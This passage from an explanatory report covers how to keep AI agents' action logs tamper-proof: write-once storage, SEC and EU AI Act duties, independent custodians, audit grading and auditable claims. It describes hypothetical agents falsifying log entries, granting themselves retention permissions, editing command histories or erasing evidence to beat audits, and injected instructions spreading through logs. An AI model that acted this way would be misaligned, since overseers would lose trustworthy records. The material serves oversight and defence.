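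Since 2022, a broker can have one of its own senior managers (a "designated executive officer") sign the written undertaking instead of an unaffiliated outsider (a "designated third party"). The signer promises to give regulators the information they need, and to download records for them if the broker fails to. The executive may appoint up to two officers as stand-ins and up to three specialists, but remains responsible.

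The officers and specialists must be employees, so the firm couldn't appoint an AI agent to either role. The executive must also be able to reach the records, directly or through a specialist. If in practice only the infrastructure agents know how to retrieve an old file, the firm probably doesn't meet this condition. The firm could test this by asking a specialist to retrieve the log for a random day three years ago without an agent's help.

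When another company stores a broker's records, it normally has to file its own undertaking with the SEC. In it, the company confirms that the records belong to the broker, agrees to surrender them on request, and promises to let the SEC examine them and to supply true and complete copies.

A cloud provider can make a weaker promise if the broker has "independent access", meaning it can regularly reach its records and hand them over without the provider's help. The provider then promises only to help the SEC as far as it can and not to obstruct it. It promises the same to the trustee who would wind up a failed broker, which matters because a bankrupt firm may have nobody left who knows the passwords. The broker remains responsible for the records regardless of its contract with the provider.

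"Independent access" means that the broker can reach its records without relying on its cloud provider, but the records can remain under the broker's control. A broker can meet all these terms with its own executive, cloud account and administrators, without any outsider holding a copy. Someone who suspects the broker itself would want an independent party to hold the records, which the rule does not require.

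The rule does require brokers to protect records against loss, either with a backup system that meets the same storage requirements as the original or with some other form of redundancy designed to ensure access. PocketOS's backups would probably have satisfied neither option, because they became unavailable along with the volume they copied.

### How write-once storage works

Early write-once storage used discs that a laser could mark only once. Most firms now use ordinary disks, with software that refuses to change or delete a file before a set date. Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, has a feature of this kind, Object Lock. The firm could use it as follows:

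1. A program collects one minute of log entries, about 7,000 of them, into a file of roughly 7 megabytes and closes the file.
2. It uploads the file with a retention date, such as six years from today.
3. S3 stores the file as a numbered version and refuses to delete that version before the date.
4. If somebody later uploads a different file under the same name, S3 stores it as a second version and keeps the first.

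The lock doesn't protect entries until the program uploads them, so for up to a minute they are in an ordinary file that an administrator can edit. An ordinary delete command can also hide a locked file. It adds a marker that removes the file from the normal list but leaves the locked version intact. An investigator who finds a gap should therefore ask for all versions before concluding that the entries are gone.

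Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, an administrator with a special permission can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period. In compliance mode, nobody can do either, not even the account owner, although closing the account still destroys the files.

| What an administrator might try | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a locked version | Works with the special permission | Fails |
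| Shorten its retention period | Works with the special permission | Fails |
| Lengthen its retention period | Works | Works |
| Upload new files with a shorter period | Works | Works |
| Delete the firm's own encryption key for the files | Leaves them unreadable | Leaves them unreadable |
| Close the whole account | Destroys the files | Destroys the files |

Governance mode would do little to protect the firm from its infrastructure agents, because they manage access rights and could grant themselves the permission. It is also hard to reconcile with the words "non-rewriteable, non-erasable". Compliance mode is safer, but the last three rows show that the firm must still keep its agents away from the retention settings, the encryption keys and the power to close the account.

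Mistakes made in compliance mode also can't be undone. If an agent sets a retention period of 60 years instead of six, the firm will pay for 60 years of storage. If the harness logs a customer's password or medical details, nobody can remove them. The firm should test its settings with short periods first and keep raw customer data out of the locked files where it can.

If the firm runs its own storage equipment, the lock may depend on a clock. An administrator who sets the clock forward by six years could make every lock expire at once, unless the equipment has a separate clock that administrators can't change. Because the infrastructure agents maintain the firm's clocks, the firm has a reason to prefer storage that another company operates.

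A lock preserves false records as well as true ones. If the harness falsely enters "approved by finance manager" beside the £8,200 payment, compliance mode will preserve that entry for six years. A lock also can't protect a record that was never stored, such as the change of bank account that the harness skipped.

### What went wrong at the fined firms

In December 2016, FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for not keeping electronic records in write-once form. The failures affected millions of records at each firm, and hundreds of millions at some. Three of the firms had also failed to keep certain records. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

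ThinkAdvisor (2016) reported that five Wells Fargo businesses paid $5.5 million of the total and RBC's businesses paid $3.5 million. Two of the Wells Fargo businesses had left about 350 million records out of write-once storage between February 2015 and April 2016.

FINRA fined the firms for leaving records open to change and did not say that anyone had changed a document, according to Fox Business' *FINRA fines Wells Fargo, others $14 million for records' changeable format*. This policy makes sense because a regulator that had to prove tampering would need evidence that the missing protection might have preserved.

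J.P. Morgan Securities lost about 47 million electronic communications that were deleted from about 8,700 mailboxes, according to the SEC's order of 22 June 2023, quoted in NYU's database of enforcement actions. The messages dated from 1 January to 23 April 2018, and the firm should have kept many of them for three years. The illustrative firm's agents write that many log entries in less than five days.

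The firm deleted the emails by accident during a project to clean up old data. Its archiving vendor had assured it in writing that the emails had a 36-month retention setting, JD Supra explains, but had not applied the setting to one email domain. NBC Chicago reports that the firm discovered the loss in October 2019, told the SEC in January 2020 and paid a $4 million fine.

By then, regulators had asked for some of the messages. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges* reports that the firm could not produce documents in eight SEC investigations and four by other regulators. The SEC called the deletion's effect on those investigations "unknown – and unknowable".

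A write-once system would have blocked the deletion only if the setting had been applied to the files. The firm relied on the vendor's letter, but it could have tested the setting, for example by trying to delete one message from each domain. An organisation whose agents configure its storage should run the same test, and a person should check the result directly, because an agent's report that the lock is on is no better evidence than the vendor's letter.

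In 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay a much larger penalty, $125 million, because employees had discussed business on personal devices and their messages never reached an archive. The firm admitted the SEC's findings, which covered messages from January 2018 to November 2020. Even perfect storage at the firm would not have preserved them. AI agents could cause a similar gap without intending to hide anything, for instance by passing instructions to each other through a shared document that nobody had connected to the archive.

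### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants (Annex III). The firm's invoice agents would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that screened its job applicants would be. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

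Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and which people verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

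Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act set the retention period. Providers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26(6), which is reproduced in *Article 26*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can override both duties. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

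Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If the firm rents a recruitment agent that runs entirely on the vendor's machines, the vendor may control the whole log, leaving the firm with nothing to keep. A rejected applicant who complained to the firm would then depend on the vendor's records, even though the vendor may be at fault. The firm could avoid this with a contract that requires the vendor to send it regular copies of the log.

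| | Rule 17a-4 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US broker-dealers | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they keep | Listed business records | Events that the system logs automatically |
| Minimum period | Mostly three or six years | Six months |
| Protection against changes | Write-once storage or a full audit trail | None in the articles on logging and retention |
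| Access for regulators | Undertakings from an executive or outside party, and from storage companies | Providers give authorities access to logs they control |

Six months of the firm's log would be about 1.8 billion entries, or 1.8 terabytes. Six months is a short time for a dispute. If an applicant learned in the eighth month that others had received the same unexplained rejection, the firm might already have lawfully deleted the log. But providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, so a description of the system could still exist after all evidence of what it did had been deleted.

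The AI Act's logging duties are not in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

The duties cover a system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that sells the first unit of an Annex III system in November 2027 can keep selling the same system without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption will be hard to apply to agents, because providers often replace the underlying model, and somebody will have to decide whether a new model is a significant change of design.

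### Evidence after a serious incident

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. It is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

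The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the AI system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 contains the same restriction.

This is weaker than a duty to preserve evidence. The paragraph does not mention logs, and letting a log expire under a routine six-month setting does not obviously involve investigating or changing the AI system. The provider must inform the authorities first, but it does not need their permission. The restriction covers only providers, but the deployer may hold the most useful records.

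Agents also make the timing harder. An infrastructure agent that notices a fault may restart a machine, install a new version and clear temporary files within minutes, before anyone knows there has been an incident. This would destroy the evidence even though the provider had not deliberately broken its duty. A sensible precaution is to have the agent copy the machine's state and logs to locked storage before it repairs anything.

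artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies, so the postponement did not move it. Its practical reach before December 2027 is uncertain, though, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those that the EU postponed.

The 2026 regulation also created a power closer to a preservation order. It put the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a coding agent from a company that trains its own models. The AI Office may order the operator of such a system to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. During an inspection, officials may copy and seal records. Ignoring a retention order can lead to a fine.

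An order of this kind can save only the records that still exist when it arrives. The operator also has to carry it out, and if the operator's AI agents run its storage, one of them will probably change the retention setting.

### Who may alter the log

The Act's articles on logging and retention don't specify who may write to a log, correct it or delete entries from it. A duty to keep a log for six months presumably forbids deleting or falsifying it during that time, but the articles don't require the company to store the log where its own administrators can't reach it, or to make changes visible. Another article, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties, but the firm's infrastructure agents are authorised and internal.

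Technical standards could fill the gap. Two relevant projects are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. European standards matter particularly because, if the EU formally adopts one for the Act, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

A standard could specify what to log without specifying who controls the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reviewed drafts on logging, documentation, evaluation and the authorisation of agents. The drafts its researchers could read describe what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim. One, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on authorising agents, requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but it creates no legal duty. Its minimum list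 of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log of the £8,200 payment could therefore meet the minimum without showing which account the money went to.

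## Placing the record with an independent custodian

An organisation can comply with Rule 17a-4 and the EU AI Act while its own agents administer every copy of its logs. It can close that gap by storing the logs with an independent custodian, which answers to neither the agents nor the managers who deployed them. The custodian's independence depends on practical details, such as whether its staff log in through a system that the organisation's agents run.

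### Conditions for independence, and how to test them

A custodian must meet seven conditions to be independent of agents that run infrastructure. The illustrative firm could test each condition before it relies on a custodian, and every year after that.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| A separate legal entity, or at least a separate reporting line | Find out who can dismiss the custodian or cut its budget. Nobody who answers for the agents' work should be able to |
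| Separate accounts, identity provider and deployment pipeline | Try the infrastructure agents' credentials and the engineers' master login on the custodian's systems. All should fail |
| A route in that can only add entries | Use the firm's upload credential to overwrite one entry and delete another. Both attempts should fail |
| Signing keys that the agents can't use | Have an infrastructure agent try to sign a false checkpoint with the custodian's key |
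| Storage that neither the same agents nor the same model family administers | List every person, program and AI model with administrator rights at the custodian |
| A duty to give investigators access | Have an outsider request the log for a random past day without the firm's help, and time the response |
| A plan for the custodian's failure or sale | Have another organisation restore a month of the log from the backup copy |

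Shared logins are an easily overlooked risk. Many companies use a single identity provider, the service that checks who is logging in, for everything. If the custodian's staff log in through the firm's identity provider, an agent that administers it can create an account for itself at the custodian. A shared deployment pipeline, the system that installs new software, carries a similar risk. If the firm's coding agents write an upload program that runs on the custodian's servers, they can put any code there. The custodian should therefore accept only data from the firm, not programs.

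The condition on model families matters because custodians may use AI agents too. The log contains text that the firm's agents have read, so a malicious instruction in a customer's email could reach the custodian's agents through the log. If the firm's agents followed that instruction, the custodian's may well follow it too if they run on the same model.

The duty to investigators has to apply even if the firm objects. The undertakings that storage companies file under Rule 17a-4 are a useful model, but a contract should also deal with practical limits. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to let them process more text per minute.

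A custodian may lose its independence, for example if the company that makes the firm's AI model buys it. The contract should let the firm's customers or insurer object to a new owner, and require a custodian that is replaced to hand over the log in a format that others can read.

### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Most arrangements will meet some of these conditions and fail others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence instead of declaring it. An audit receives three grades, and the lowest is the overall result.

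| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the audited agent share | What the evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | Nothing. It is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent, but not by whoever runs the log |
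| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm pays | At most a cloud provider | Any change after an outsider has witnessed the record |
| 3 | A regulator or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Fabrication before the record reaches a witness, too |

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade as the overall grade because a dishonest firm needs only one weakness. An auditor under the firm's control may sign anything, and an honest one can still be misled by altered evidence or miss faults because it shares the agent's blind spots. In their example, a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the firm's own model on the agent's reports, so the overall grade is 0.

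The illustrative firm would also get a 0 if internal audit used an agent on the same model to read the log. Control would get a 1 because internal audit is a second team. The model would get a 0 because it is shared, and the evidence would get a 0 because the infrastructure agents can edit the log. Moving the log to a custodian with outside witnesses would raise the evidence grade to 2, but the overall grade would stay at 0 until the auditor used a different model.

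#### Why a second agent on the same model finds little

The scheme's treatment of shared components comes from reliability engineering, where a common cause, such as a power cut, can disable a machine and its backup together. Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults of some kind, and an auditing agent on the same model also misses 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the auditor would catch nine in ten of the faults the first agent missed, and both would miss 1% of all the faults.

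Ghanem and Al-Bander instead assume that 90% of each agent's misses have a common cause. The probability that both miss a fault is then

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²

where γ is the probability of a miss with a common cause, and q is the probability that one agent misses a fault for its own reasons when there is no common cause. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The common-cause part is γ = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.
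2. Each agent's total miss rate is 0.10 = 0.09 + 0.91q, so q is about 0.011.
3. The probability that both miss is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 0.0901.
4. Of the faults that the first agent missed, the auditor also misses 0.0901 ÷ 0.10, or 90.1%. It catches 9.9%.
5. If the internal audit team reports 60% of what the auditor catches, the firm learns of 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%.

The 5.9% figure comes entirely from assumed parameters, including the 90% and the 60%. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% across the other values that Ghanem and Al-Bander tried, and nobody has measured it in a real audit.

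The formula also shows why adding more auditors on the same model helps little. Under these assumptions, they all miss the same 9% of faults, no matter how many auditors there are. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that the real minimum could be lower, because some agreement between auditors may come from faults that are hard to find.

Using another company's model helps, but probably less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. A custodian can avoid much of this problem because its main checks don't need AI. An ordinary program can compare hashes, and an outsider can run the same program and get the same result.

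Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations show that the overall grade can mislead. They suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. In their model, an internal team with a different AI model and the strongest evidence gets an overall grade of 1. Yet in the worst case it finds 51.6% of faults, while an audit that scores 2 on every scale finds 45.8%. Buyers of audits should therefore ask for all three grades.

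A high evidence grade also doesn't show how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that hashed public web addresses. 74 of its readings stopped at the same size limit, about 8 megabytes. The hash of such a reading is correct, but it may cover only part of the content. A custodian should therefore record whether each upload finished and what the firm left out.

### Four arrangements compared

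The firm could keep its record in four main ways, with very different amounts of data.

| Arrangement | Data held outside the agents' control | If the agents alter the firm's own log | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate administrators inside the firm | Full copy, 3.65 terabytes a year | Staff can prove the change and restore the original | The firm's managers |
| A locked account at a cloud provider | Full copy, 3.65 terabytes a year | Staff can prove the change and restore the original | Whoever can close the account or destroy the encryption keys |
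| An outside witness that holds only checkpoints | 1,440 checkpoints a day, with about 17 megabytes of root hashes a year | Anyone with the log and the checkpoints can prove the change, but nobody can restore the original | Whoever can delete the log |
| A custodian that holds full copies | Full copy, 3.65 terabytes a year | The custodian can prove the change and restore the original | The custodian, alone or together with the firm |

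Giving the copy of the log a separate administrator would protect the firm against a single rogue agent, which may be enough for an internal dispute. But the firm's only two engineers both hold the master login, so the compliance officer or internal audit would have to run the copy. An outsider who suspects the firm itself has little reason to trust either, because the same managers could instruct everyone involved.

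A locked cloud account protects the record better if it is separate from the account that the infrastructure agents run. The compliance officer could open one with a different provider, turn on compliance mode, and give the agents a credential that can only upload. The agents then couldn't shorten a retention period or close the account. But providers eventually close unpaid accounts, and agents pay this firm's invoices, so a person should check that the payment has gone through.

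A witness is by far the cheapest outside party to use. With one checkpoint a minute, it receives 1,440 a day, but up to about 6,900 entries are exposed between checkpoints. An agent that knows the schedule could act just after one checkpoint and alter its entries before the next. More importantly, a witness can't restore missing entries. If the agents delete the entry for the £8,200 payment, the checkpoints prove that the firm can't produce the log it committed to, but they don't show where the money went.

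A custodian with full copies can supply the missing entry. It can also shorten the exposed period to a few seconds by receiving each entry as the recorder writes it. It should receive them directly from the second writer, because a copy of the firm's storage would include any changes the agents had already made. The stream would average about 1 megabit a second, less than many video calls use.

Storing six years of logs would cost about $440 a month at the price assumed earlier, so storage costs are not a strong objection to full copies. The custodian's staff would cost much more, and analysing the record is also expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse its evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, according to Hall and Thompson. A custodian's contract should therefore specify who pays for an investigation, because a supplier who can't afford to analyse the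 record gains little from a right of access to it.

A custodian that holds full copies could itself alter the record or lose part of it. The firm can reduce this risk by also using several outside witnesses, because the custodian then can't rewrite an entry without contradicting the witnesses' checkpoints. This combination is the best option for a firm whose records outsiders must rely on.

### Confidentiality and the risk of one large store

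The strongest practical objection to giving the custodian full copies of the record is that they contain whatever the agents have read. The firm's customers may not have agreed to let another company hold their files, and a custodian with many clients would attract thieves.

Encrypting entries before they leave the firm removes much of the risk of storing them with a custodian, because a thief who copied the custodian's storage would get unreadable data. Emirdag (2026) warns in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* that an encrypted log would still reveal each agent's identity and the time of every action, which can show a competitor how busy a business is. The custodian should protect that information as carefully as the entries.

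If the entries are encrypted and only the firm has the keys, it can refuse to decrypt an embarrassing entry or claim to have lost the key. If the custodian holds the keys as well as the entries, a thief may get both. The firm could instead split each key into three parts, using a method called secret sharing, then keep one part and give the others to the custodian and a law firm. Any two parts would be enough to decrypt an entry, so the firm couldn't block an investigation alone and the custodian couldn't read customers' files alone.

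The custodian also can't tell whether an encrypted entry contains a payment record or random characters. Two of the key holders should therefore decrypt a small random sample every week. Otherwise they might not discover that the firm had sent useless data until somebody needed the records.

An attacker may want to destroy evidence without reading it. Splitting keys doesn't help with that, but keeping a second encrypted copy with another custodian does, and the extra storage is cheap.

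### Deleting personal data without breaking the record

Data-protection law can require an organisation to erase personal data, but a custodian's storage is supposed to prevent erasure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has exceptions, such as for data an organisation needs for a legal claim, but they are unlikely to cover everything that 5,000 agents read in customers' files.

One solution is to remove an entry's content but keep its hash. Kodathala does this in the aiAuthZ gateway, which encrypts the content of its log. When a person asks for erasure, the gateway clears the encrypted content and leaves the rest of the row in place. The hash chain still passes its checks because the hashes haven't changed.

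Compliance-mode storage doesn't allow entries to be cleared. The firm can instead destroy the key, which makes the encrypted entry unreadable though it stays in storage. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, however, deleting an entry's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the key for its batch can recompute it. Destroying the batch key would also make the other 99 entries in the batch unreadable, unless the firm had first protected them with new keys. Even then, anyone who keeps the master secret can recover the deleted batch key, because the software computes every batch key from that secret.

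It would be simpler for the recorder to create a separate random key for each customer and encrypt every entry about that customer with it. When the customer asked for erasure, the key holders would destroy that key and any backups. The recorder should use the same key to encrypt the random value it adds to each entry before hashing, or somebody could still guess a short entry from its hash.

Anyone who can order the destruction of an encryption key can destroy evidence. For example, an agent that had changed a supplier's bank account could send the custodian an erasure request in the name of the supplier's contact person. The custodian should therefore have a person confirm each request with whoever supposedly made it, check whether the entries it would erase matter to an open dispute, and record the destruction in the log.

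Destroying a key may or may not count as erasure in law. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the question open and note that the answer depends on the country, the retention policy, and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. Emirdag leaves erasure to the custodian. The firm should settle the question with a lawyer before it locks anything for six years.

### Proposals for agents' records, and what each still trusts

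#### The IETF draft on evidence custodians

Emirdag's draft is the most detailed of the recent proposals for custody of agents' records. It adapts SCITT, a set of draft internet standards for signed statements about products and software, and requires an "Evidence Custodian" that is independent of the organisation running the agents. The custodian may have no financial or operational interest in how the agents behave. If one organisation plays both roles, the draft treats the guarantees as void. For the £8,200 payment, the process would go like this:

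1. The firm's software creates a record of the payment, because the draft covers any action that moves money. It also covers actions that change a contract, use regulated data, affect a person's rights or can't easily be undone.
2. The software replaces sensitive details with hashes, adds a sequence number and the hash of the agent's previous record, and signs the result.
3. The custodian checks the signature, the sequence number and the link to the previous record. It rejects a record that the firm's software captured more than 300 seconds before submission.
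4. The custodian stores the record permanently and returns a signed receipt.
5. An auditor can later verify the record without help from the firm.

A gap in the sequence numbers shows that somebody removed a numbered record, but there is no gap if the software never numbered the action, as when the harness skipped the change of bank account. The draft requires the firm to store its signing key in a separate hardware device to limit tampering, but that doesn't help if the infrastructure agents are allowed to use the device.

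The custodian's record contains hashes of the agent's input and output, with optional summaries, so an investigator would still need the originals from the firm. The custodian could replace a lost log only if the draft's scheme were combined with encrypted full copies.

Emirdag describes collusion between the firm and the custodian as the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. Together they could invent or remove records, and a reader who relied only on the custodian's receipts would not notice. Outside witnesses would make collusion harder, but the draft doesn't require them. The draft also requires P-256 signatures, which Valsorda suspects are no longer safe, and leaves post-quantum methods to a later version.

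Internet drafts are not binding. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and each is valid for at most six months. This one was set to expire on 15 October 2026. A firm and its insurer could still make the draft's terms binding on themselves by writing them into a contract.

#### Hosted witnesses and who pays them

In Kuan's logging package, halo-record, a witness periodically stores only the number of records and the latest hash in the chain. Zorz explains that a company can run its own witness, but this would prove nothing to its customers. Kuan therefore plans to offer a hosted witness and use it to fund the project.

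A customer has to trust the host to be honest and to keep its old values. The companies that the host watches would presumably pay it, and experience elsewhere suggests that this is a problem. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors wrote less reliable reports when the factories chose and paid them.

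A witness has less room for favouritism than an environmental auditor, because it only checks whether two hashes match. But it could delay a warning or accept a convenient story about a software fault, and a full custodian could be slow to answer an investigator. The firm's insurer could choose the custodian and pay it out of the premium, which would meet the highest standard for control in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme. Kuan said insurers were starting to ask about such records. A long contract that the firm can't cancel after an unwelcome report would also help.

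#### Anchoring in a blockchain

Publishing hashes on a public blockchain, known as anchoring, removes the need to choose a host. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with alternatives such as a timestamping service or a transparency log, whose operators the parties must agree in advance to trust. With a public blockchain, the parties need to trust only that the network will keep running and won't rewrite its history. The researchers consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. They recommend a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral intermediary, as might happen between the firm and a supplier's bank.

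Anchoring still depends on several things outside the blockchain:

- Readers have to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm.
- Somebody has to notice if the firm publishes late.
- Somebody has to keep the log itself.
- The firm has to keep the account's key away from its agents. If two published hashes conflict, Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule is to accept the earlier one, so an agent with the key could publish the hash of a false log first.

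Ethereum's own transactions also rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so they may share the weakness that Valsorda suspects in other signature methods.

In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) suggests publishing a separate hash for each high-risk action, such as a change of access rights, and batching routine ones. The firm could treat changes to suppliers' bank details as high-risk. Brömme also warns that compromised logging software could hide a real message and publish the hash of a harmless substitute.

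#### Attested hardware

Attested hardware addresses that kind of substitution. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can compare this hash with the published program's hash to confirm which version is running.

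Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway for an agent's tool calls in this way but have not built it. An infrastructure agent could still switch the gateway off, but it couldn't quietly install a version that left changes to supplier records out of the log. The signed hash would have to cover the gateway's settings too, because changing a setting could create the same gap, and the gateway would have to be the agent's only route to its tools.

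The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that attestation shows which code ran but doesn't show that the code behaved correctly, and that even their highest grade fails if an attacker defeats the chip's protection.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, published in August 2026, that used the technique. The auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini model without revealing its questions to Google or seeing the model's weights. Google was still part of the chain of trust. The pilot did not store a log, but similar hardware could let an investigator search a custodian's encrypted records without seeing unrelated customers' files.

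### When more auditing hides more

All these arrangements make violations easier to prove, and they may also change what the agents do. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model in which an agent chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to spend hiding it. The agent breaks the rule if its gain outweighs the effort of hiding the violation plus the expected penalty.

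An example with invented numbers illustrates their main results. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by breaking a rule and loses 1,000 if an audit catches it. It can act openly, edit its command history, or erase every copy of the evidence.

| What the agent does | Cost of hiding | Chance that an audit detects it | Share of tasks to audit to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts openly | 0 | 100% | 1% |
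| Edits its command history | 3 | 10% | 7% |
| Erases every copy | 5 | None | No share is enough |

The last column is the net gain divided by the product of the detection chance and the penalty. For the edited history, that is (10 − 3) ÷ (0.10 × 1,000), or 7%.

If the firm audits 0.3% of tasks, the agent does best by breaking the rule openly. It expects to gain 10 and lose 3, and the firm catches it in 0.3% of cases. If the firm audits 1% of tasks, the agent no longer benefits from acting openly, so it edits its history. An audit then detects only one violation in ten, so the firm catches the agent in 0.1% of cases, a third as many as before. Above 2%, the agent does best by erasing everything, and the firm catches no violations. The extra auditing can still deter some violations, since an agent with less to gain might stop breaking the rule altogether, but it makes the rest harder to find.

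Raising the penalty doesn't help in the last case, because the agent never expects to incur it. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit rate can deter every type of agent. With an independent custodian, the agent would have to give up much more to erase the evidence. If erasing the custodian's copy meant giving up more than 10 points, the agent in the example would no longer do it, and auditing a little over 7% of tasks would deter the violation.

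Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance what the auditor will check, and penalties can exceed the loss of the reward for the task. They consider a company that trains its own model and can set penalties in training. The illustrative firm rents its models, so it has little control over penalties. A custodian can still protect the firm's evidence and keep its audits unpredictable by choosing the sample only after the entries have arrived.

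The model is theoretical, and real agents may not weigh costs and penalties as neatly as it assumes. Gans and Holden note that a stated penalty may not change an agent's preferences, and that hiding evidence may use none of the agent's own resources if it uses the company's computers.

Adding automated checks also creates work for people. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find in a different model that a regulator who invests only partially in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. They conclude that when people have to review each alert, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection. If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the firm's entries, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. The firm's small audit team would probably learn more by taking 20 random payments from the custodian's copy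 each day and comparing them with the bank's records.

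## Checking a claim against the record

A firm may claim that "a manager approves every large payment" and offer its log as proof. An auditor can use a program to check the log's hashes, signatures and witnessed checkpoints. If they all pass, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the entries since the firm committed to them, but not whether managers approved the payments. To find that out, the auditor has to settle what the firm's claim means and then compare the log with records written by others.

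### Fixing the claim before anyone looks

Zhao and colleagues, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict. They adapted the idea from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria and whether the evidence is obtainable. "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone opens a log. The illustrative firm's claim about payments could pass it if the firm rewrote it like this:

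| What the claim must specify | The firm's claim |
|---|---|
| The policy and its version | Payment rule, version 4: a manager must approve the amount and the account before an agent pays more than £5,000 |
| The actions and the period | Every payment above £5,000 that an agent sent in November |
| The records and who writes them | The agents' log (the harness), the payment gateway's log (its outside operator), the approvals (the approval system) and the statement (the bank) |
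| The decision rule | Each payment needs an earlier approval for the same amount and account |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original, and a reader can now see what it leaves out. For example, an agent could split an £8,200 invoice into two payments of £4,100 without violating it. Defining the terms in advance also stops the firm from deciding, after an unapproved payment is found, that a chat message counts as approval.

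The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and every one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

*Auditable Agents* proves that one missing field can make a claim undecidable, however many other events the log contains. For example, if the firm's approval records leave out the account number, collecting more of them won't show that a manager approved the right account.

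### An email agent in five evidence states

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented teaching example, without running an agent. In the example, an organisation has an agent that summarises the documents in a folder and emails them to people. The organisation says "a person approves every external email".

The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the organisation in March 2026. Under the policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends such an email. The grant is a permission from a separate authorisation server, and it names the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

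The agent writes one log, the authorisation server writes another, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes a third. The example goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
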